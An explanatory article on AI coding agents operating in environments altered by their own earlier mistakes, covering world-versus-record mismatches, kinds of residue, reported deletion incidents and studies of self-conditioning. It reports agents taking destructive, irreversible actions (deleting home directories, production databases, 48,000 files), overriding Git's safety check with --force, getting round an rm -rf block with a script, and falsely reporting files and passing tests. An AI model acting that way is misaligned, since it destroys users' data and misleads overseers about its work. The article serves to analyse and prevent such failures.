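# AI agents working in environments changed by their own earlier errors

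## What agents leave behind when they make mistakes

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results. Agents edit source code, administer databases, place orders and start programs, sometimes for hours and over several sessions. When an agent makes a mistake that changes something, the change remains after the agent moves on to its next step. For example, a misnamed file stays on the disk, and a duplicate order stays in the shop's system. The agent, or another one that takes over later, then has to work in an environment altered by the earlier errors. Most experiments on this problem date from 2025 and 2026.

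### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own turns text into text. It cannot edit files, run tests or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Those abilities come from the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its history and sets its permissions. For example, the AI company Anthropic's glossary describes its coding tool Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

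*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition that requires four parts: a loop that alternates between reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings; some way to manage what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. "Harness" can also mean the software that runs benchmark tests, but an evaluation harness grades the work afterwards, whereas an agent's harness operates during the work.

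Bolin describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user. The model does not change between queries, so its only information about its earlier steps is the text that the harness includes in the prompt.

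An agent's closing message is often the least important thing it produces. Bolin notes that the primary output is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine.

### Why actions outlast the memory of them

A run is one continuous attempt at a task. During a run, the prompt grows with every tool call, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history gets too long, harnesses compact it by replacing it with something shorter. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A new session starts without the earlier conversation. Crashes, restarts and usage limits can also cut a run short.

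The agent's changes to its environment do not expire. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, notes that a persistent workspace lets an agent build on its earlier progress but can also carry forward incorrect intermediate state. The effects reach further when the agent changes something outside its own machine. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that deploys software through an outside service. The deployment takes effect immediately, and other people's programs may already be using it before a later step reveals a conflict.

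An agent's history can disappear while its effects remain. If an agent crashes halfway through editing a set of files, according to Mraz and colleagues, its replacement can either redo the reasoning from the start or infer from the half-finished changes how far its predecessor got. Some engineers plan for this by keeping a task list on disk, outside any conversation. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a setup in which a restarted agent reads such a list and continues from there. Without the list, the agent would have to rediscover what was in progress and might duplicate work that another agent had already claimed.

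### World and record

In a formal study, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the world from the record. The world is the state outside the model that the agent's actions change, such as files, database rows, processes and remote services. The record is what the agent is shown about the past, including its earlier actions, their results, summaries and notes. Pakhomov and colleagues add that nothing ensures that the record describes the world correctly.

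An agent's conversation history can stop matching its environment without anybody making an error. Programmers often keep several versions of a project, called branches, and switch between them. When a Claude Code user switches branches, the files in the folder change but the conversation history does not. Likewise, editing the history does not change the environment. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing turns from the prompt "undoes neither a file write nor an outbound request".

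After each action, the tool returns a message about whether it succeeded. This message, the receipt, links the record to the world at that step. A receipt is only evidence, because the software that produced it may have checked just that the request was well formed.

An agent may have to raise a time limit in a settings file from 30 seconds to 60. It calls an editing tool, which returns a message that the file has been updated. But the tool passed the change to an open editor window that has not saved it, so the agent's record contains a confirmed edit while the file on the disk still contains 30. If the agent then runs the program, the program stops after 30 seconds, and the agent can't tell why from its record. It may conclude that 60 was too low and raise the limit again, or look for a fault in code that has none. Reading the file back from the disk would have shown that the limit was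 still 30.

In *Agent edits sometimes not saving file to disk*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes the agent repeating a failed edit. The agent reads the file, finds its change missing, and calls the patch tool, which changes nothing, and then the build fails. It repeats this until the user notices and saves the file by hand. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's report on Google's Antigravity coding environment, describes a larger mismatch between what the agent reported and what was on disk. The agent announced new files and passing tests, but a search of the whole disk found no such files. The agent also gave a fluent account of what had gone wrong inside it, but the disk search, not this account, establishes the mismatch, because a model's explanation of its own workings is weak evidence.

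The record of a tool call can also show a failure when the call succeeded. For example, a shop might accept an agent's order, but the reply gets lost on the way back. Even when the record is accurate, a successful tool call does not establish that the agent completed the task correctly, or even that it used the result faithfully (*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, 2026).

### Common kinds of residue

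Residue is state in the world or the record that an earlier error left behind. Some kinds turn up again and again:

- Oddly named files. On Windows, `nul` is the name of a device that discards whatever a program sends to it. Claude Code can run its commands there through a Unix-style shell, in which the right name is `/dev/null`, and a command that uses `nul` instead creates a real file of that name. Such files caused errors in a text editor made by the developer Rick Strahl, because Windows treats them as a device. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* mentions a folder that an agent had named `~`, the character that a shell expands into the user's home directory.
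- Half-applied database migrations. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column. Where the database cannot treat the script as a single unit, a failure in the middle leaves the earlier changes in place. MySQL is such a database. Its all-or-nothing guarantee covers single statements, according to Django's *How to create database migrations*, part of the manual for a web framework, and developers using Django with MySQL have to unpick a failed migration by hand before they can try again.
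- Stale locks. Many programs create a lock file to show that they are using something and delete it when they finish. If the harness kills the program at a time limit, the lock stays, and later commands refuse to start.
- Orphaned processes. An agent starts a web server in the background to try out a page, and the run ends without stopping it. The server keeps its network port, so the next server cannot start, or a later test reaches the old version of the page.
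- Duplicate orders or cloud resources. An agent that has lost the reply to a purchase, or to a request for a rented server, may simply send the request again. Retrying is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.
- False notes in memory. Many harnesses let an agent save notes for later runs. *StateWise* (2026) covers notes that were incorrect when the agent stored them, notes that went stale, notes that conflict with newer evidence and notes that apply only somewhere else.

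The last kind belongs to both the world and the record. A memory file is an ordinary file, but it becomes part of the record whenever the harness loads it. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever is less, at the start of every session, so a false line near the top comes back each time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence merely because the retrieval system ranks it higher.

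Residue also varies in how hard it is to remove. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so a user can restore the old contents, but according to Anthropic this protection does not cover databases, outside services or deployments. Nobody can unsend a payment, so the remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. An unused temporary file may only take up disk space, and deleting it can be riskier than leaving it alone.

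### What makes self-made residue different

Programs left stale locks and broken migrations behind long before language models existed. When the agent itself left them behind, some things become easier and others harder.

An agent's own errors are easier to trace than outside failures. The agent's history won't show why a disk failed or a network went down, but if the agent created a stray file, the command that did it may still be in the prompt. If not, it may be in a log. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. After compaction or in a new session, the log may still exist, but the model can't see its contents until the agent opens it.

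An agent's trust in its own work makes its mistakes harder to notice. It has little reason to recheck a settings file it wrote an hour ago, because the file has the name, location and style it would expect, and the record may include confirmation that the agent wrote it. Defenders can search for an attacker's material more easily because it comes from someone with no authority over the task. Ding and colleagues describe poisoned memory that an attacker plants during an ordinary interaction and that takes effect much later, after the attacker's session has ended. A false note that the agent wrote itself can also lie dormant, but a filter for foreign instructions would not catch it because the agent had permission to write it.

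The agent may also repeat the reasoning that produced the error. Unlike many network outages, a misunderstanding usually doesn't clear up by the next attempt. The `nul` file came from a sensible inference, "This is Windows, so unwanted output goes to `nul`", which is false in that particular shell. If the agent deletes the file but still makes the same inference, its next command of that kind creates the file again. One reader of Strahl's post wrote of getting it "all the time". The problem is worse when the agent's check rests on the same misunderstanding as its action. For example, an agent that has mistaken the test database for the live one will look for damage in the wrong place and find none.

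### Five steps of a good response

A sound response to residue has five steps: notice, attribute, check, repair or leave, and report. They apply, for example, when the harness stops an agent's software installation at its time limit and the stale lock file left behind blocks the next installation.

An agent can easily notice the failure in this case because the refusal comes with an error message, whereas an unsaved edit gives no such signal. An agent that notices a failure may still not act on it, and one that acts may not recover. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) therefore treats noticing, acting and recovering as separate things to measure.

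Attributing the lock means working out who or what created it, when and why. The evidence for this is called provenance. Many programs write their process number into the lock file, and the agent may find its own interrupted command in the record at the minute the lock was created. If it doesn't, the lock may belong to a colleague or another agent on the same machine.

The agent next needs to check the current state of its environment, such as whether the process that made the lock is still running or whether the interrupted installation left half a package behind, because it can't determine this from the history alone. In *From Trace to Fix*, Huang and Lim (2026) stress that the action that caused a problem, the symptom that exposed it and the state that now needs repair can be different, and that an old failure in the history may no longer need repair by the time anyone looks. For interrupted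 work, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping enough information on disk for a replacement agent to distinguish completed steps, pending steps and uncertain outside effects. Blindly retrying an action whose outside effect is uncertain can duplicate that effect, for example by placing a second order.

The agent has grounds to repair things or leave them as they are only after it has established their state. For example, deleting a lock is reasonable if its process is dead and the lock is the agent's own, but if the process is alive, the lock is still needed. When the agent cannot establish the state, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for it to stop and tell someone explicitly that the state is unknown.

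An agent can misreport its work even when it made no earlier mistake. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks that arise from an agent's own conduct without any attacker, has a category for false reports of state. In one example, three files upload and two fail, but the agent tells the user that all five went through. The user then has no reason to send the two missing files. An agent that reads the report in a later run starts with the same false belief, and has less evidence to correct it than was available in the first run.

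## How a small error becomes a danger to later steps

In most of the incidents below, residue did little harm until an agent tried to clean up and deleted something else.

Nearly all of these accounts come from one affected user each, often on Reddit or a vendor's forum. The main exception is OpenAI's account of deletions by its model GPT-5.6, for which the company looked into several reports. Several accounts rely only on the agent's own explanation of its mistake. People also post about spectacular losses and rarely about cleanups that went well, so the reports show how this damage can happen but not how often it does.

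### The directory named `~`

The misnamed folder `~` comes from issue 12637 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, dated 28 November 2025. According to Docker, which sells isolated environments for running agents, the agent later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~` and deleted the user's home directory. Docker doesn't explain how the directory came about, but a common way is to put a path in quotation marks. For a user called ana, working in `/home/ana/project`, the sequence could run like this:

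1. `mkdir -p "~/backup"`. The agent wants a backup folder in ana's home directory. A shell replaces `~` with the home directory only if the character stands unquoted at the start of a word. Here it is inside quotation marks, so `mkdir` creates a folder literally named `~` in the project, with `backup` inside it. The command succeeds and prints no error.
2. `ls`. The listing shows `~` next to the project's other folders. The agent concludes, correctly, that the folder is a mistake and that it made the folder itself.
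3. `rm -rf ~`. The agent copies the name from the listing, this time without quotation marks. The shell replaces `~` before `rm` starts, so `rm` receives `/home/ana`. The option `-r` deletes a folder with everything in it, and `-f` suppresses any questions.

The agent's reasoning is sound until the last command. It correctly identifies which folder to remove and who made it. But `ls` prints a name as the file system stores it, while the shell treats some characters in a command as instructions.

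The safe form is `rm -r ./~`. The word now begins with a dot, so the shell doesn't expand the tilde, and `./` restricts the command to the current folder. Leaving out `-f` also helps a little. In *Becoming Homeless*, the developer Hansen describes making the same mistake by hand with `rm -r ~`. He realised what was happening when `rm` asked whether to delete a write-protected file from his `.ssh` folder, a prompt that `-f` would have suppressed. By then his home directory was empty, but he had a weekly backup.

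Putting `echo` in front of the command would have revealed the error, because `echo rm -rf ~` prints `rm -rf /home/ana` and deletes nothing. But the shell must expand the path in the check just as it would in the deletion. If the agent had inspected its target with `ls "~"`, where the quotes prevent expansion, it would have seen the stray folder's contents, taken them as confirmation, and then deleted the home directory.

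Some deletions of a home directory have no known connection to an earlier mistake. In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's later analysis of the log, which identifies the final `~/` as the cause. Nobody knows why the agent added it. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a user reports asking Cursor for help with a web demo, after which the agent ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`. The Mac's built-in protections blocked some of the deletions.

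### Home directories mistaken for temporary ones

In July 2026 several people reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their data. The technology investor Matt Shumer said it removed almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it deleted his production database, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, replied that the company had investigated "a handful of reports".

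According to the explanation reproduced in Willison (2026), the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox to confine its commands or automatic review. The model tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

`$HOME` holds the path of the user's home directory. Many programs keep their settings there, so pointing the variable at an empty folder is an ordinary way to try out a program without touching the user's own settings. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't include the exact commands, but the shell's rules allow at least two ways to make this mistake:

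- The harness starts a fresh shell for each command. The agent sets `HOME=/tmp/scratch` in one command and runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the next, by which time the variable has its old value again.
- The agent puts both on one line, as `HOME=/tmp/scratch rm -rf "$HOME"`. The shell fills in `$HOME` before the new value takes effect, so `rm` receives the real home directory.

Quotation marks would have prevented the `~` accident but don't help here, because the shell still fills in variables inside double quotes. A temporary variable with its own name would avoid the problem, since a lost value would leave an empty string instead of the path of the user's home directory.

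OpenAI's explanation fits Shumer's loss better than it fits Lemos's. A production database usually runs on another machine, so deleting a home directory wouldn't remove it. Sottiaux described only the most common pattern, and other causes are possible.

In August 2026, a Reddit user described a related confusion after asking Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent thought it had put the backup in the wrong directory and ran `rm -rf` on a folder under `/c/Users/`. In the Unix-style shell it was using on Windows, `/c/Users/` is another way to write `C:\Users\`. The agent mistook the unfamiliar path for a misplaced copy and deleted the user's real profile.

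Listing the folder first might not have helped, because a backup of a profile contains the same folders as the profile. The creation date would have been a better clue, since a backup made minutes earlier can't be years old.

### Links that lead out of the folder

A correct path can also lead somewhere unexpected. Windows has a kind of link called a junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds by following such links.

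Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there, instead of removing the junctions themselves.

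The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment for software that analyses stock-options data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the whole account rests on one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. Antipov adds that no one has independently confirmed how many files the developer lost.

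A dry run, in which the script lists files without deleting them, could have exposed the problem if it had resolved each path to its real location. The list would have shown that about 87% of the files were outside the mirror. With unresolved paths, the list would have looked fine, because every path began with the mirror's name.

*Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists a similar, earlier Claude Code issue in which `rm -rf` followed junctions and wiped the user's profile.

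An agent can know about this danger and still cause a loss while guarding against it. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that his agents left junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. In August 2026 he asked Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and empty it afterwards.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable suggested detecting agents that were still running, to avoid deleting files in use, but Guillemot found the code too complicated. Fable then started a fresh copy of itself to review the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to older models, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8.

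Guillemot (2026) recounts in *Bad news* that Opus 4.8 noticed a link inside `/tmp` could cause a deletion to reach data elsewhere. It wrote a "safe" delete script meant to work only inside `/tmp`. To prove that the script would reject other targets, it ran the script on the home directory. The script carried out the deletion, and Guillemot lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work. The junk in `/tmp` remained. A decoy folder outside `/tmp` with one worthless file would have tested the same thing. The Tom's Hardware headline suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, but a single run can't show whether Fable would have chosen a safer test.

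### Paths that get lost between shells

On 21 July 2026, an Antigravity user was downloading journals in bulk when a minor download error occurred. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user describes telling the agent to stop, "delete the local working folders created in this session" and start again. The deletion reached the root of the C: drive and wiped the user's files and parts of Windows.

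The user's evidence for the cause is a message in which the agent identifies the command as `rmdir /s /q \`. The `/s` option deletes a folder with all its contents, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. A backslash on its own means the root of the current drive. If the message is accurate, the command was missing the name of the intended folder and contained only the backslash.

The post is inconsistent in some details. It first calls the loss irreversible, but the user later writes that most of the files came back from cloud copies. It also says the agent ran commands without supervision, but a later reply describes granting one permission request after another because everything had worked for so long.

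Other Windows users report similar losses. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user describes an agent that tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently emptied the whole workspace. The tool had passed the command to PowerShell, which passed it to the older `cmd` shell, which ran `rmdir`. Each has its own rules for quotation marks and special characters, and the user thinks the folder's name was lost as the command passed between them. The command ran until it hit a time limit of about 14 seconds, far longer than deleting a small test folder should take.

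The forum post *Claude deleted my one week work!*, by Saw_Moe, describes a conflicting folder named `[id]`. PowerShell treats square brackets as a wildcard that matches any one of the letters between them, so a plain command for a folder of that name can miss it. The agent used `cmd` to delete the folder and, by its own later account, removed the entire web application. The command it quoted had been running for more than 16 minutes and contained no folder name. Google replied that it had escalated the matter for investigation.

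In both cases, a harness could have treated the long running time as a warning. Removing a small folder takes well under a second, and stopping the command early would have saved whatever it had not yet deleted.

### Commands whose target is stored elsewhere

Some commands delete things without naming them. In 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs a free online school for data engineers, lost his production database to one such command, `terraform destroy`. Terraform is a tool that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. It keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes whatever is on that list.

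Grigorev gives his own account in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was working on a new laptop and wanted to add a second project to his existing setup. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart, but he wanted to save money by sharing resources. He had forgotten that the state file was still on his old computer. With an empty state file, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. The agent was running without permission prompts and had already started creating them when he stopped it.

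Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the new, duplicate resources, not to touch production, and to show him the list first. While the agent deleted the duplicates one by one, he copied over an archive containing the real state file, and the agent unpacked it into the folder Terraform was using. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy` to save time. Grigorev agreed, not realising that the list of resources it would delete had changed.

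Before the agent unpacked the archive, the command would have removed duplicates, but afterwards it removed the production system, including the network and services that Fortune (2026) mentions. Running `terraform plan -destroy` shows what Terraform would destroy without destroying it. Grigorev had asked to see the list for the one-by-one deletions, but neither he nor the agent repeated the request when the method changed.

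The database held two and a half years of coursework, according to a post by Grigorev quoted in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. Grigorev doesn't blame the agent, since he approved the command. He says he wouldn't have made this mistake by hand, because he would have known what was in the folder.

A similar loss occurred in July 2026 with Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To compare structures, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 ran the comparison command `prisma migrate diff` and gave the address of the production database as the shadow database.

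Prisma emptied the database and rebuilt it from an out-of-date folder of migrations, although the command's name suggests that it only compares things. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the old migrations had never included them. This account, too, comes from one Reddit user. The project was personal, and the developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources.

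### Losing files without deleting them

Ordinary commands, not just cleanup, can destroy data if an earlier step failed unnoticed. In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the command to create the folder failed and the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

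On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file. If the agent moves `a.txt` to `new` and no folder has that name, `a.txt` becomes a file called `new`. Moving `b.txt` to `new` then overwrites that file. According to the AI Incident Database, each of Gupta's files replaced the one before, and only the last remained.

The original error was small: a folder was missing. Every later command would have been correct if the folder had existed. The agent later said, as quoted by Slashdot, that the folder command had "likely failed silently", so even this part of the explanation is a guess. Checking the destination after the first move would have shown a file where the folder should have been, before any data was lost.

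In a Claude Code issue from April 2026 on yurukusa's list, the agent moved about 1,500 files into a subfolder to keep them safe, then deleted the parent folder, which destroyed them.

In another case, the agent gave no destructive command. In *claude code ate my repo*, the blogger spikelab describes setting up two automatic scripts around Claude Code. One added each file the agent edited to the index, the file where the version-control system Git lists what to include in the next commit, or saved version of the project. The other made the commit when the agent stopped. When the index became corrupted and disappeared, the first script created a new one that contained only the file just edited. The second script then made a commit from that index.

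Git treats a file that is missing from the index as deleted, so the new commit recorded 875 deletions. An automatically generated message described the commit as the removal of "archived logs and obsolete project files". Anyone skimming the project's history would have mistaken the deletions for routine cleanup.

### Why nothing stopped the deletions

In most of these incidents, the agent chose its target by name, and something changed what the name referred to before the deletion. The shell expanded the name, a link redirected it, or a new state file replaced the list used to look it up. Rereading the command more carefully helps little when the command looks right. The agent has to check what the name refers to at that moment with the program that will do the deleting, because another program may interpret the name differently.

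The agents also treated the target as theirs to remove. Sometimes the target was correct and this belief was the only error. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one out-of-date worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same Git project. The agent removed all 29 active worktrees, along with their uncommitted changes.

Claude Code can create such worktrees for its own tasks, so in a sense it was cleaning up its own folders. But a folder the agent made can still be in use, just as a lock is still in use while its process is running.

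Git normally won't remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes, but the agent used `--force`, which overrides this check. The `-f` in `rm -rf` and the `/q` in `rmdir /s /q` turn off confirmation prompts that might otherwise appear. Agents have a practical reason to use these options, since an unanswered prompt can leave a command hanging until the time limit.

Human approval was a weak safeguard too, because the person sees the command as the agent wrote it. Neither `rm -rf ~` nor `terraform destroy` shows what will be deleted. Grigorev and Gaubert both approved what their agents proposed. Docker also describes an October 2025 case in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root of the file system and deleted every file its user, Mike Wolak, owned, although he had left permission prompts on. A prompt that displayed the resolved path, or the number of files to be deleted, would help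 the person decide whether to approve the command.

Blocking particular commands isn't enough either. Grigorev recalls a post about a user who had blocked `rm -rf`, only for Codex to write a Python script that did the same thing and delete the files. Restricting which folders the agent could write to would have stopped both methods. Docker recommends this and sells a product that does it, but the argument doesn't depend on that product. Grigorev likewise concluded that an agent working on development in his cloud account shouldn't be able to reach production.

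Several of these losses were severe because the deletion also removed the means of recovery. In the junction case, the local Git history was in a folder inside the project, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Amazon's cloud service deleted Grigorev's automatic backups together with the database. He got the data back only because Amazon had kept a hidden copy, which took the company about a day to restore. In the December 2025 case, the Mac's home directory held the saved passwords for every application, including the credentials that Claude Code needed to reach its own model.

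## Why errors in an agent's context lead to more errors

In the incidents so far, agents' errors caused damage by changing the environment. Errors also affect an agent through its context, because a wrong answer or a failed command stays in the prompt and the model reads it again before every later step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models err more often when their context contains their own earlier errors, and they named this self-conditioning.

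### A test with running sums

The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

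All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop means the models were making new mistakes more often.

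One possible cause is the growing length of the prompt, since models often do worse with long inputs. To separate this from the effect of the errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 100 even when every earlier reply was right, which shows the effect of length. With the length unchanged, accuracy at turn 100 fell further when more of the earlier replies were wrong, so the errors also had an effect.

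Larger models were more accurate with long histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, answering without a reasoning phase, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose.

Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a transcript full of wrong sums plausibly continues with another wrong sum. The same tendency to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Sinha and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for the repeated errors, since the experiment measures the effect and not its cause inside the model.

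Something similar happens in programming. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 on coding problems after five earlier turns that presented wrong solutions as the model's own replies. Accuracy fell by 36% on average. In multiple-choice tests of smaller models, five wrong turns did more harm than one. After ten, at least three-quarters of each model's wrong answers repeated the planted one, which the researchers had picked at random. However, every turn repeated the same question, which makes copying easy, whereas an agent's next step usually differs from its last.

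### The horizon formula

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets H steps in a row right with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s gives the horizon, the length of task that the model completes at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the horizon is about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it is about 693, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can handle a task about ten times as long.

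The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, regardless of what happened before, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only to derive the formula, and their own experiment contradicts the first.

Accuracy can also vary for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a model always gets 99 of them right and the same one wrong. Its average accuracy is 99%, so the formula gives it a 37% chance of success, but its real chance is zero. *LEAD* (2026) describes this bottleneck in long puzzles, where even a majority vote over several attempts doesn't help with a step that the model consistently gets wrong.

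Models can still complete long chains, though. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried the intermediate values of MD5, a standard checksum calculation, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the ones before. By the formula, a 50% chance of finishing such a chain without an error requires about 99.65% accuracy per step.

A calculation with invented rates illustrates what changes when errors feed errors. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. If the rate stayed at 1%, 100 steps would contain one error on average. With the higher rate after a mistake, the expected number is about 2.5:

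- The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so first mistakes contribute 0.63 errors on average.
- On average, about 36.6 of the 100 steps come after a first mistake. At 5%, they contribute another 1.83 errors.

The chance of a run with no errors is 37% either way, because the higher error rate applies only after the first error. Self-conditioning of this kind therefore doesn't shorten the horizon as the formula defines it, but it raises the average number of errors in runs with at least one from 1.6 to 3.9. This matters for an agent that can repair its mistakes, since each additional error may leave more changes to find and undo.

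### Old errors carried forward

A model can also pass on an old error without making a new one. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, without a reasoning phase, on a 400-step bookkeeping task and scored three abilities separately. For each record, the model had to recognise whether the record's code had come up before (duplicate recognition), copy the code in capitals and add two numbers (local processing), and write down how many records it had handled so far (counter tracking).

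Of the three abilities tested over 20 runs, only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. Its chance per step of a first error rose from 0.19% in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Local processing showed no clear change, and the counter was right in all 8,000 steps. A second set of runs on another machine gave much the same result.

Self-conditioning probably doesn't account for the whole rise in duplicate errors. When Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, duplicate errors still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 after it, though eight errors are too few to be conclusive. After step 200, the model also had many more codes to remember, some from 300 steps earlier.

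Serval next overwrote a single reply in the model's history, adding 10 to its counter. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. It added one correctly each time, but every later result was 10 too high. A false note in an agent's memory can cause the same kind of error.

When the test program included the correct count in each message, all 20 runs returned to it, usually at the next step. The program already knew the true count, but an agent would have to get it from a reliable source, such as the environment itself.

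Irrelevant text also caused errors. A block of it before every record broke the counter in all 20 full-length runs. In shorter runs of 200 steps, the same block broke the counter in 15 of 20, but in none when the correct count followed each block. When the correct count was stated only once, after the first error, the counter recovered and stayed right to the end in only 4 of 15 runs.

### Whether reasoning protects a model

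In the sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when they wrote out a chain of thought before answering (their reasoning mode). The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong.

The experiment doesn't show why earlier errors didn't lead these reasoning models to make more. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for right answers instead of likely continuations. Sinha and colleagues also removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the prompt, which may have helped. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier replies.

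Asking Gemma 3 models, which lack a built-in reasoning mode, to think step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning, or making more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Asking them to recheck the total at every turn helped at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed.

The closest tests from 2026 use other tasks and show only partial protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check these solutions before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

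| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, but these columns cover only 13 and 21 problems, so differences of a few points are not reliable. The open models lost much more. On most tasks, their accuracy still dropped substantially when they were told explicitly in the prompt that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, their new solutions also resembled the wrong draft in structure, so more than the draft's final answer influenced them.

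The drafts came from a few of the open models, so most models were reading another model's mistakes. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B worked from its own previous answer, right or wrong, and its accuracy declined from round to round.

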